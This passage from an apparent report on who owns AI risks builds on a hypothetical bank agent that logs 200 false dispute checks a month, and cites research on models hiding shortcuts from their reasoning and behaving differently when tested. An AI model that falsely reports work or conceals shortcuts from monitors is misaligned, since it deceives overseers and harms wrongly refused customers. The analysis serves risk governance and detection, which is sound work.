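Suppose IT does make the comparison and finds the 200 false records. The bank would then want to know why the agent wrote them. Perhaps the merchants' system sometimes timed out, and the agent filled in a required field anyway. Perhaps the model's training had rewarded reports that looked complete. Or the agent might have skipped the check to finish sooner and hidden that it had done so, much as the tutorial agent hid that it had broken a rule.

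All of these causes would produce the same log, but they need different owners. IT can repair the timeouts. If training is the cause, the company that built the model would have to change it. If the agent is concealing what it does, the bank should worry about every job it has given the same model, not just card disputes.

The agent's written reasoning might settle the question, if the vendor lets the bank see it. A passage about hiding the missing check would be strong evidence, but not finding one would be weak evidence, because in Google's run more than a third of the shortcuts eventually went unmentioned. Cheng adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

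The bank can still act before it understands the cause, for example by stopping the agent from closing a dispute until the merchants' system confirms that somebody opened the record. This would work whether the cause was a timeout or concealment. Uncertainty about intent is therefore a more serious problem for anyone whose duties depend on it, such as a developer deciding whether it has a reportable incident in California, or a security team whose remit covers only hostile acts.

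### Whether this is just model error

A model validator could reasonably object that this is ordinary model error under a more alarming name. The agent's output is wrong in 0.5% of disputes, and the refused customers lose the same money whether or not the error is called deception. Validators already measure error rates. On this view, the bank needs better measurements, and a new category for deception would only start arguments about what a machine intended.

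Much of this is right. The customers' losses don't depend on intent, and good validators can find false records. Suppose they choose 400 disputes at random each month and compare the agent's log with the list kept by the merchants' system. If 0.5% of the records were false, they would expect to find two each month, and if 2% were false, eight. Even at the lower rate, they would find none in about one month out of seven, so the problem would not stay hidden for long.

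The objection fails for validators who measure errors by reading what the agent wrote. If the agent recorded that it had skipped a check, reading 400 logs would also turn up about two cases. If it recorded the skipped checks as completed, reading all 40,000 logs would turn up none. A larger sample gives a better estimate of ordinary errors, but here it would only make validators more confident in the same wrong estimate.

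Ordinary errors also tend to stay the same when people look for them, but a model that can detect a test might make every check while the validators are watching and skip some afterwards. A perfect result before launch would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. Attempts to correct the behavior can also backfire. If the bank asked its vendor to train the agent on what reviewers find in the logs, the agent's false entries might become harder to spot, just as words about shortcuts became rarer in Google's run while signs of the shortcuts themselves increased.

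None of these differences depends on what the agent intended. A confused agent that always fills in the box damages the log as much as one that intends to deceive. Instead of "deception", the bank could therefore list "false records of work done" in its register, which validators may find easier to accept. It would still have to treat false records as a separate risk from wrong decisions, because it needs evidence not written by the agent.

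With that evidence, the model team could be a real owner of the risk. It would know the rate of false records, and it could require the disputes department to restrict the agent or stop using it. But somebody would first have to give the team that duty, and an American bank can't assume this has happened, because the regulators' guidance on model risk now excludes AI agents. If the false records came from the model's training, the team could contain them but not remove the cause, because the model belongs to the vendor.

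## When the cause lies with the developer and the harm with the deployer

Suppose the bank with the false records learns what caused them. The company that built the model had rewarded it in training for reports that looked complete, so the agent fills in the box for a check whether or not it has done the check. That company is the developer, and the bank is the deployer, the organization that puts the model to use. Because the cause lies with the developer and the harm with the deployer, the choice of taxonomy affects which company appears responsible, as well as which department.

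### One defect in two registers

If both companies sort risks by cause, the developer files the defect under training, where its researchers can work on it. The bank files it under "vendor's model", and its vendor team waits for a new version. Nobody at the bank looks for the 80 customers the agent wrongly refuses each month. If both companies sort by harm, the bank's compliance team helps those customers, but the developer may have no entry for the defect. The cardholders aren't the developer's customers, so their losses may not count as a consequence in ISO's sense.

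The most useful combination is a developer that sorts risks by cause and a bank that sorts them by harm, because each then has an entry it can act on. The opposite combination is the worst, because the developer records harm to the bank's customers, the bank records a fault in the developer's model, and each expects the other to deal with it. The bank would still have an entry for the risk, but the entry's owner would need to do more than write to the vendor.

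The companies also have different evidence and different remedies.

| | Developer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| How the model learned to write reports | Can examine and change it | Can do neither |
| The agent's log | Can read it only if the contract allows | Can read it |
| The merchants' system's list of opened records | Has no access | Can compare it with the log |
| Cardholders' losses | Hears about them from the bank, if at all | Knows about those that come to light |
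| The same fault at other companies | Can ask its other customers | Has no way to find out |
| Remedies | Retrain or withdraw the model | Restrict the agent or change vendors |

Neither company can easily diagnose the problem alone. A developer that read the log would see only a completed check, because the list that contradicts it is at the bank. The bank can prove that the entries are false but can't explain them. Sensible precautions can make this worse. If the bank's privacy office insists that the vendor store no customer data, the developer will have no logs to examine.

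Now suppose fifty companies use the model for similar work and each gets 200 false records a month. That makes 10,000 in total, but each company knows of at most its own 200, and one with thresholds like the bank's would not escalate them. Only the developer could add them up, and it relies on its customers to report them. If it found the fault, one change to the training could help all fifty companies.

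### What 272 experts thought

In the largest study of who should deal with AI risks, experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

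The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT Domain Taxonomy, each expert covering only the risks they knew about. They considered seven types of actor:

- developers of general-purpose models
- developers of specialized AI systems
- deployers
- infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data
- governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies
- users
- affected stakeholders, such as a job applicant whom an AI system rejects

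For each risk, the experts rated every actor's responsibility from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (how far it has the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). Obligation and capability are close to the duty and the means in this report's test for a risk owner. The definition doesn't mention information, so an expert could reasonably hold a developer fully responsible for false records it cannot see.

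General-purpose developers had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governance actors for most. Affected stakeholders had medians of 2 or 3 for most risks. Users were rated "moderate" at most in the results, although in the discussion they are grouped with deployers and infrastructure providers as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Users and affected stakeholders were rated the most vulnerable groups, with median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk.

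This is a little surprising, because most of the 24 risks are harms, and sorting by harm should point to deployers. The definition may explain it, since anyone who has to consider causal influence will think about where a harm came from, even if the list names only the harm. A company could probably assign different owners to the same risks by asking "who can prevent this?" instead of "who should look after the people it hurts?"

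The definitions of two of the risks include deceptive model behavior. "AI misalignment" covers models that might deceive people to achieve their own goals, and "dangerous capabilities" includes the ability to deceive. Both belong to the system safety domain, where the experts were especially likely to agree that general-purpose developers were highly or primarily responsible. Saeri and colleagues argue that for these two risks, deployers or users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms.

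The experts thought those harms could be catastrophic, meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance of such a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% without further precautions and 12% with practical, affordable ones. For misalignment, the figures were about 17% and 9%. The argument for relying on developers is much weaker for false records in card disputes, which the bank can limit by requiring confirmation from the merchants' system.

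### How much agreement the ratings show

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median. (Their supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) If the median was 4, nearly four in ten experts could have chosen something else, mostly 3 or 5. This is a reasonable standard for a five-point scale, but experts could meet it while disagreeing about whether developers were the main party responsible or one of several.

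A single rating also combines three questions that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge they did not separate: who could act, who should act and whose failure to act would matter most. Suppose one expert thinks a bank has a strong obligation to deal with false records but almost no capability, while another thinks it has a moderate amount of both. Both might give the bank a 3, and the rating would then not distinguish an owner in name only from one with some ability to act.

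Another difficulty is that the fixed list gave the experts no separate category for an agent that falsely records a check. This problem could come under misalignment, lack of robustness or false information, so their ratings can't show who they would have chosen for it.

The panel may also have favored one side. Only nine experts reported working at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities, so few would have known first-hand what a developer can change. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and the result would suit banks because they are usually deployers. The bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

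Some experts argued that responsibility lies with the deployer. One said that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy because they choose the vendors, decide what data to send and set how long to keep it. Another said that security weaknesses are in the system around the model, and that no system can be expected to secure itself. A third thought deployers should match the system to the task, but gave developers a higher rating than before because they don't communicate their models' limits clearly. The researchers selected these comments partly for their distinct reasoning, so the comments don't show how many experts agreed. They do suggest that experts' answers depend on which part of the system they have in mind.

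More data might not settle this, because Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, such as how much weight to give a distant cause versus a close one. They also asked who *should* act, not who does.

### When several companies are responsible

Sharing responsibility can provide "defense in depth", in which each company's safeguards catch some of what the others miss. It can also produce what Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility but none of them owns it.

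Suppose the developer's tests and the bank's tests each catch half of all faults like the one in the disputes agent. If the two sets of tests work independently, only a quarter of the faults will get through. But if both companies read only the agent's log, the bank will miss whatever the developer missed, and half the faults will get through.

Now suppose the tests are independent but each company relaxes because it knows the other is checking. If each catches only a fifth of the faults that reach it, 64% get through both. One careful company working alone would have caught more. Adding a second responsible company therefore helps only if it has different evidence and doesn't reduce the first one's effort.

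Saeri and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with general-purpose developers and governance actors, and have everyone else add protection. They worry that developers and governance actors could weaken together, because a developer that slows down to be careful may lose business to competitors and so have a reason to press governments for weaker rules. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules.

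### What European law assigns

The EU's AI Act is the broadest attempt so far to write such rules. It assigns duties according to a company's role and the AI system's purpose, not what went wrong. The main roles are "deployer" and "provider", which includes companies that develop a system and put it on the market. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also covers importers and distributors.

The most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and assessing credit. The recruitment agency whose model invented details about applicants would probably be using a high-risk system, while the bank's card disputes agent probably isn't one. Even if the agency and the bank had rented the same defective model, the law would treat them quite differently.

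Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life and correct or withdraw the system if it breaks the rules. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the deployer finds a serious incident, it must tell the provider. This helps get information from the company where the harm occurs to the company where the cause lies. It wouldn't help much with false records, though, unless the deployer compared the logs with evidence that the agent didn't write.

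Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which took effect in August 2025. They must provide documentation to companies that build on their models, explaining what the models can and can't do. The documentation won't cover a defect that the developer hasn't noticed.

A deployer can also become a provider. If a recruitment agency starts using a general-purpose chatbot to evaluate applicants, it counts as the provider of a high-risk system under the 2024 text. The agency takes on a provider's duties but still can't retrain the model. The original provider must supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the original provider's terms could therefore leave the agency owning the risk in name only.

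The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, amended the Act to postpone them. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The recruitment agency's system is stand-alone, so the agency has about a year to work out which duties are its own.

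The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause. The amendment also bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the bans take effect on December 2, 2026 and cover both putting such a system on the market and using it. A developer and a deployer can each break them, so each is responsible for complying. This approach works well for systems that nobody should have, but it would be hard to apply to an ordinary office agent that occasionally writes something false.

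### What vendors accept

Where the law assigns no duty, companies depend on contracts and on what vendors are willing to fix. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes a security company's attempts to report flaws in several AI tools. Some of the flaws let outsiders steal data or corrupt an AI system's memory. Almost all the vendors replied that they were responsible only for the security of the model itself. They considered other problems "out of scope", including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

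This account comes from a single company that sells security, and a vendor's rules for accepting flaw reports differ from its contracts with customers. Still, the replies show how a vendor could use a cause-based boundary to limit its responsibility. The false records should fall inside that boundary, because the model's training caused them. But the bank would have to show that the cause was training and not, for example, a timeout in the merchants' system, and the vendor holds most of the evidence about training.

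A contract could deal with some of this in advance. The bank could ask for access to the agent's written reasoning, notice before the model changes and a deadline for investigating faults. It could let the vendor examine the logs of disputed cases without storing everything else. For high-risk systems, the 2024 text of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its component suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The bank's disputes agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the bank would have to negotiate. A large bank might succeed, but the appliance shop would almost certainly have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

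### Taking part without controlling the model

Contracts and the AI Act both leave most of the work of managing risks to the companies that build or use the system. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that risk management should depend less on them. It proposes that people should not need control of a model to help manage its risks, so that outsiders with relevant knowledge can take part.

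Making each component safer may not prevent the harm. The essay's example is Hurricane Katrina. After the levees failed, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and better levees would not fix those problems. Developers and deployers can make a similar mistake if each looks only at its own product.

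The essay also expresses doubt that companies will look hard enough. It cites research by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that companies' routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want them to find. Companies also tend to fit new duties into existing routines and staff. A risk register that sends each new AI problem to a familiar department could easily filter out the same kind of information.

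The Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that policymakers start with a harm and map the technical and organizational parts that contribute to it. Deployers would assess their own uses of AI but not risks to society as a whole. Governments and companies would bring in outside experts and pay for shared testing facilities, which would help small deployers such as the appliance shop.

For the disputes agent, such a map might include the card network, which handles payments for many banks. The network can't change the model, but it could compare refusal rates and notice a rise at every bank using the model. No single bank could find this pattern, and the developer might not have the data.

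The essay calls many criticisms of model-focused regulation persuasive, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a single change to a model can reduce many risks at once. Each view suits some cases better. Retraining is the obvious remedy for an agent that learned to write false records, but it would not have helped with the Chicago gunfire system, where the harm came from how the police spent their time.

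Wider participation mainly improves the information available. It could also make the accountability sink worse, because each new participant is another party that the others can expect to act. If the card network reports the rise in refusals to both the bank and the developer, the two companies need to have agreed beforehand which of them will stop the agent.

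## Evidence that risks fall between categories or lack an owner

The appliance shop, the recruitment agency and the bank with the false records are all invented, and real organizations may manage better. The evidence about real organizations concerns three questions that people often confuse: whether real cases fit the categories on a list, whether different people put the same case in the same category, and whether organizations name anyone to deal with it. A list could do well on one question and badly on the other two.

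### Whether real cases fit the categories

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tested this for AI agents at work. They took 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if an agent did each task or helped a worker with it. They then added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study in which testers tried to make live agents misbehave.

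They then tried to match every case to the 12-category list of generative AI risks in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). The language model matched the imagined scenarios, and the researchers matched the real cases by hand. They grouped the unmatched cases into themes, and each theme became a new subcategory or, if it fit no existing category, a new category.

The resulting list has 15 categories, which suggests about three new ones. The exact number is unclear because the number of subcategories fell from 48 to 44, so the researchers must have merged or dropped some. The paper's main text doesn't include a list of the new categories or the number of cases that failed to match. The researchers identify one category, "geopolitical and security risks", that came entirely from real cases and not from any of the 8,356 imagined scenarios. A company that wrote its risk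 register by brainstorming could miss a whole category in the same way.

La Malfa and colleagues also checked how well ten earlier lists covered their 15 categories. Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination. None fully covered operational failures, and eight omitted them. Only two fully covered manipulative behavior by agents, while the other eight either treated deception as something people do with AI or didn't mention it. Manipulative behavior was also rare among the imagined scenarios, appearing in 8 of 8,356. The researchers warn that this doesn't estimate how often it happens, because the frequencies depend on what a language model wrote.

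The new list covers all the scenarios the researchers built it from, as expected. For a fairer test, they used scenarios they had held back. They asked 26 workers in software, data science, design, healthcare and finance to classify five scenarios each using the new list, the generative AI list and the MIT Domain Taxonomy, with the option to answer "no good fit". The "classification success rate" was 97.7% for the new list, 96.2% for the generative AI list and 96.9% for the MIT taxonomy. If success means that the worker found a category, workers found no category for only three to five of the 130 cases with each list.

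So cases that fit no category seem to be rare. But with the MIT list, 52% of all choices went to "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which is largely a residual category. A list with a large enough residual category will leave almost no cases unmatched, and that doesn't help anyone find an owner. One worker, a family doctor, had a case in which a patient risked getting the wrong medication. She found that the MIT list emphasized the technical failure over the danger to the patient.

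Some cases go without a category because too little is known about them, and adding categories would not help with these. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. For 112 (8.4%), the reports didn't contain enough detail to assign a category of harm to an individual child.

### Responses that were missing from the list

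In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how people responded to AI incidents. They started from another MIT list, the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories. They collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and used a language model to identify those that described a response, which left 6,893. The model then gave each article's responses up to five labels.

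Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 belonged to nine subcategories that the researchers had added. That is 40% of the total. (The paper's headline figure of 67% compares the new labels with the old ones, not with all of them.) Most of the additions fall into four new categories:

- restricting or withdrawing a system
- legal and regulatory action
- financial remedies, such as compensation
- avoidance and denial

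Air Canada is an example of the first. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, the airline suspended its chatbot completely after an incident that cost it only US$482 in refunds.

The 40% is a share of responses, so it doesn't measure what share of risks lack a category. It probably also reflects what journalists write about, since a lawsuit is more newsworthy than a quiet repair. The researchers counted articles, so a famous incident may count several times. They checked 300 of the classified texts by hand and judged accuracy by whether they agreed with each other, but they reported no measure of agreement.

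Even with these reservations, a list compiled from frameworks missed much of what happens in practice. The added category most relevant to ownership is avoidance and denial, which covers organizations that reject responsibility or deny that any harm occurred instead of changing anything. If an organization responds to a risk only in this way, the risk arguably has no owner there, whatever the register contains.

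### Whether people file the same case alike

Two people who sorted cases at random would still agree now and then, so researchers usually correct for chance. The most common correction is Cohen's kappa, which *SoK* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity incidents, defines in this way:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people at a bank sort 100 incidents into "data" and "model". Each puts 80 under "model", and they agree on 80 incidents. By chance they would agree on 68, with 64 that both call "model" and 4 that both call "data". Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. On the usual scale, this is only "fair", despite the 80% agreement. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, also works with more than two people. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 is high enough for firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only for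 tentative ones.

Jiao and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of taxonomy, because the same people coded each incident by both its harm and its "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved, such as malicious use or poor reliability. A failure mode is much closer to a cause than to a harm, though it is not always the root cause. They measured agreement between the coders on 150 random incidents, before the coders discussed their differences.

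Other studies each measured agreement on only one kind of list. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (2023), two trained coders sorted privacy incidents into types of privacy risk. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted faults in working AI services into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures.

| What people sorted | Cases compared | Agreement |
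|---|---|---|
| Harms in incidents involving children | 150 | Alpha 0.73 |
| Failure modes in the same incidents | 150 | Alpha 0.67 |
| Types of privacy risk | 65 | Kappa 0.94 on average |
| Root causes of faults in AI services | 31 | Kappa 0.89 |

The top two rows slightly favor sorting by harm. I wouldn't rely much on a gap of 0.06 from one set of cases, and Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional. The bottom two rows suggest that people can sort consistently by either method when the subject is narrow and the rules are clear. Comparisons between studies are also risky. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier review that found agreement depends on the number of categories and how much training the coders get.

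Some evidence points in the other direction. Three people labeled five security incidents for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) and disagreed most about harm. But two of them had much less background in that area than the third, and five incidents is a tiny sample.

Where people disagree matters for ownership, as does how often they disagree. Jiao and colleagues had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use. At a bank, the fraud or security team handles a malicious user, and a manager handles a careless one.

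Causes are probably harder to code from outside the organization. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) warns that public reports may contain little technical information, and suggests that coders infer a likely cause from similar past incidents and expert knowledge. This is sensible, but it could make the labels more consistent without making them more accurate, because one early mistake could spread to every similar case. The engineers in the table sorted faults from production systems, where technical details are usually easier to get.

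High agreement also doesn't show that the shared answer is right, since everyone who read the disputes agent's log would agree that it had made its checks.

Risk registers are likely to vary more when companies let a language model fill them in. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, compared a model's labels with a person's on 474 passages. For labels from a list of ten risk categories, the average overlap was 0.33, measured as the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose (Jaccard similarity). For example, if the person chose "privacy" and "fraud" and the model chose "privacy" and "security", the overlap would be one in three. No second person labeled the passages independently, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the model and how much from the list of categories.

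*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes how its editors refined the definitions, examples and procedures for a CSET taxonomy of harms. This reduced disagreement but didn't eliminate it, partly because people brought different personal and cultural experiences to the work.

### Whether organizations name an owner

Surveys of ownership mostly ask who is in charge of AI in general, which is a much easier question than who owns a particular risk. One of the more detailed is the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, and Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered in spring 2024. They named these functions as having primary responsibility for AI governance:

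| Function | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% |
| IT | 17% |
| Data governance | 10% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Security | 5% |

In the survey, privacy, legal and ethics teams, which mostly deal with harms, add up to 50%, compared with 27% for IT and data governance, which mostly deal with causes. An organization could therefore sort its risks by cause and still give responsibility for AI to people who are used to thinking about harm. The survey probably overstates the role of privacy teams because of who ran it. The missing 18% includes functions such as product development and executive leadership, so it doesn't represent the share with nobody in charge.

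The report recommends that privacy or ethics and compliance teams lead, because respondents were more confident about complying with the EU's AI Act when one of these teams was in charge. The figures were 67% for privacy and 74% for ethics and compliance, compared with 36% for IT. This is a weak argument, since respondents can be confident about complying and still be wrong, and an IT department might be less confident because it knows more about what the systems can do wrong.

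Many organizations also divide AI governance among several functions. In a summary of the same research, IAPP (2025) lists the functions that have or will have additional responsibility for AI governance, with privacy, legal, security and IT each above 50%. This could mean healthy cooperation or many split risks, and the survey can't distinguish between them. Perhaps more telling, 44% of respondents to the main report named the lack of a clear mandate as a challenge in reporting on AI governance.

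ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports answers from more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and related jobs. When asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% named the head of information or technology, 13% named the head of information security, and 20% didn't know.

Employees who answered "don't know" may work at companies that do have a risk owner. But they would be likely to notice a problem, and they can't report it to an owner they can't name. The 28% who named the board or executives may have identified only a nominal owner.

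The poll also gives some idea of whether owners have the information and means to act. Only 43% were highly confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 20% didn't know how people oversaw AI decisions. 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA adds that only 12% reported a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. If these answers are roughly right, risks with an owner in name only are probably a more common problem than risks with no owner listed in the register. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits from worrying results, but it published its sample size and the share of respondents who gave each answer.

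Interviews help explain why responsibility is unclear. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some professionals described departments that didn't want to be responsible for AI compliance, especially the paperwork, and thought another department should do it. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which the work often fell to informal "compliance champions", who translated between lawyers and engineers but had few resources and no formal authority. These champions may be unable to get a problem fixed even when they are the only ones who understand it.

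Surveys by consultancies and vendors suggest the same, but they deserve less weight. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that most enterprises have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens when the risk becomes an incident. Schellman sells AI governance services, so it has a reason to find a gap that those services could fill. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) reports that an IBM survey found two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not "fully control". Hardly any managers fully control what they are accountable for, so the figure is surprisingly low.

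### Why a category is not an owner

None of the evidence on fit or agreement measures ownership, and a risk that has no category can still have an owner. For example, operational failures are missing from eight of the ten lists that La Malfa and colleagues examined. But if an AI agent brings down a warehouse's ordering system, the operations manager is responsible for the problem, will hear about it within minutes, and can usually switch to another process.

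In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues easily classified the incident, coding the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms and the failure mode as poor reliability. Under the harm label, the case would probably go to the school's lawyers, and under the failure label, to the vendor's engineers. But Jiao and colleagues trace the incident's severity to the procedure around the detector, which didn't require a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response. Whoever runs security at the school could change that procedure, but neither label leads to them.

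### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study seems to compare who owns risks under cause-based and harm-based taxonomies, although one may exist. Experts in the Delphi study judged which kinds of company should act, not which functions within a company, and they all rated the same list.

Much of the material for comparing cause-based and harm-based taxonomies is already available. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes both kinds. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), but a comparison would need only a sample of incidents.

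Researchers could recruit fifty organizations that use AI and give each the same forty cases. Half the organizations, chosen at random, would sort the cases by cause and the other half by harm. Several employees in each organization would separately name the function that should act on each case. The researchers would then calculate kappa for the functions named rather than the categories chosen, since it matters little if two people choose different categories that lead to the same function.

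Next, they would visit each named function and ask whether it accepts the duty, whether a report of the problem would have reached it, and whether it could get the system changed. They would then classify each case as owned, nominally owned or unowned. If 30% of cases lacked a real owner under one list and 20% under the other, about 290 independent cases per list would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cases from the same organization resemble one another, so the study might need three times as many. Fifty organizations could supply that number.

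The cases would have to include some that never reached a public database, because a harm-based list has an advantage when the harm is already in the news. A fairer set would include near misses, faults with no known cause, and false records like those of the disputes agent. For false records, a better method than asking questions would be for researchers, with management's permission, to plant false entries in a test copy of an agent's log and time how long it takes for someone to find them and have the agent stopped.

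## Ways of assigning owners that do not rest on one list

Until somebody runs such an experiment, organizations have to assign owners without knowing which kind of list works better. Five arrangements make the list matter less, and an organization could combine several of them. The false records in card disputes are a fair test of these arrangements, because the agent wrote 200 such records a month even though every function at that bank did its job.

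### A register with both cause and harm

A risk register can have one column for causes and another for harms, so nobody has to choose between them. Each entry also names a lead owner, the functions that help, and a rule for settling disputes about who leads. The risk team would normally keep the register, but someone more senior has to apply the rule because a risk team can rarely order compliance or IT to take on work.

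Serious incident reports under the European Commission's code of practice already cover both harm and cause. A developer that follows the code records what the harm was and who suffered it, the chain of events, and the root cause. The first report is due 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model contributed to the incident, depending on the kind of harm, and it can omit the root cause. The final report must include the root cause and is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. The developer also records which information it doesn't have yet. This kind of report would have suited the Arkansas home care case, where the harm was clear long before the cause.

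The code doesn't specify which function leads while the cause is blank, so a company would need its own rule. It could be as short as this:

1. Until somebody establishes the cause, the function that can limit the harm soonest leads.
2. After that, the function that can change the cause takes over, once it has accepted the entry in writing.
3. If two functions still disagree after five working days, the chief risk officer decides.

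The rule needs a deadline and a person who decides, though five days is arbitrary. The bank's entry might then look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent records a check it did not make |
| Harms | Honest customers refused, false claims paid, payment details sent to old addresses |
| Cause | Unknown; perhaps timeouts, perhaps training |
| Lead owner | Head of card disputes |
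| Helpers | IT, compliance, fraud, privacy, the vendor team |
| Evidence | The merchants' system's list of opened records |

The register's main benefit is that somebody adds up the cases across functions. If 2% of records are false and a quarter of the harmful ones are discovered, the register would show 180 cases, while no single function would reach its threshold of 100. But at 0.5% the register would show only 45, and it wouldn't reach 100 until about 1.1% of records were false, when the agent would be writing more than 440 false records a month.

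Even this works only if three departments recognize their cases as the same event, which is hard when the log lists the agent's checks as done in every case. A flag naming the agent would help, because a clerk can fill it in without knowing what went wrong.

The register also does not ensure that the named lead owner actually owns the risk. The head of card disputes could be named in a complete and accurate entry and still never see the merchants' list. Each extra column also gives busy people another field where they may guess.

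### Ownership by activity

Measure 8.1 of the European code assigns responsibility by what people do rather than by what might go wrong. Executives who run an activity own the risks it creates, and other people watch them. The code distinguishes four responsibilities. The last column of the table is an inference, since the code covers only developers of the most advanced models.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the code | Likely equivalent at the bank |
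|---|---|---|
| Ownership: managing the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of the activity, such as the head of research or product | Head of retail banking, and the disputes manager below |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run such an activity, such as a chief risk officer | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance that the process is adequate | Internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Internal audit |
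| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board's risk committee |

This is close to the three lines model, but it specifies the board's role. Companies can divide the work in other ways, but the European Commission presumes that a company following this scheme has met the measure. Top management assigns the responsibilities and oversees the resources for them.

Measure 8.2 requires those resources to include staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge", which ISO's definition of a risk owner leaves out. A company that took both measures seriously would come fairly close to giving its owners the duty, the information and the means.

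Assigning risks by activity also makes it harder for owners to pass problems to someone else. A head of research can't say that a training fault belongs to the privacy team, because she ran the training. The worry is that she also has the most to gain from finishing the model on time. To address this, the code keeps the monitoring executive out of research and product work and calls for incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. A code alone can't determine whether a chief risk officer can delay a model that the rest of the company is waiting for.

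In the card disputes, the scheme would make the developer's head of research responsible for the training that taught the model to fill in the box, but she would first have to hear about the problem. Under the code, developers are to inform customers and other outsiders of direct channels for reporting serious incidents, but 200 false entries at one bank are probably too minor to qualify. At the bank, the scheme would make the disputes department responsible, which already owned the risk under the three lines model but couldn't see it. The bank would therefore gain nothing from copying Measure 8.1 unless it also copied Measure 8.2 and then asked what information the department lacked.

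Ownership can also be disputed where two activities meet. Suppose the developer's researchers rewarded complete-looking reports, and its product team then built a form that rejects blank fields. Both teams contributed to the result, and each team's executive owns part of it. The code allows a "cascading responsibility structure", in which executives pass duties to the managers below them, but that doesn't settle a dispute between two executives of the same rank.

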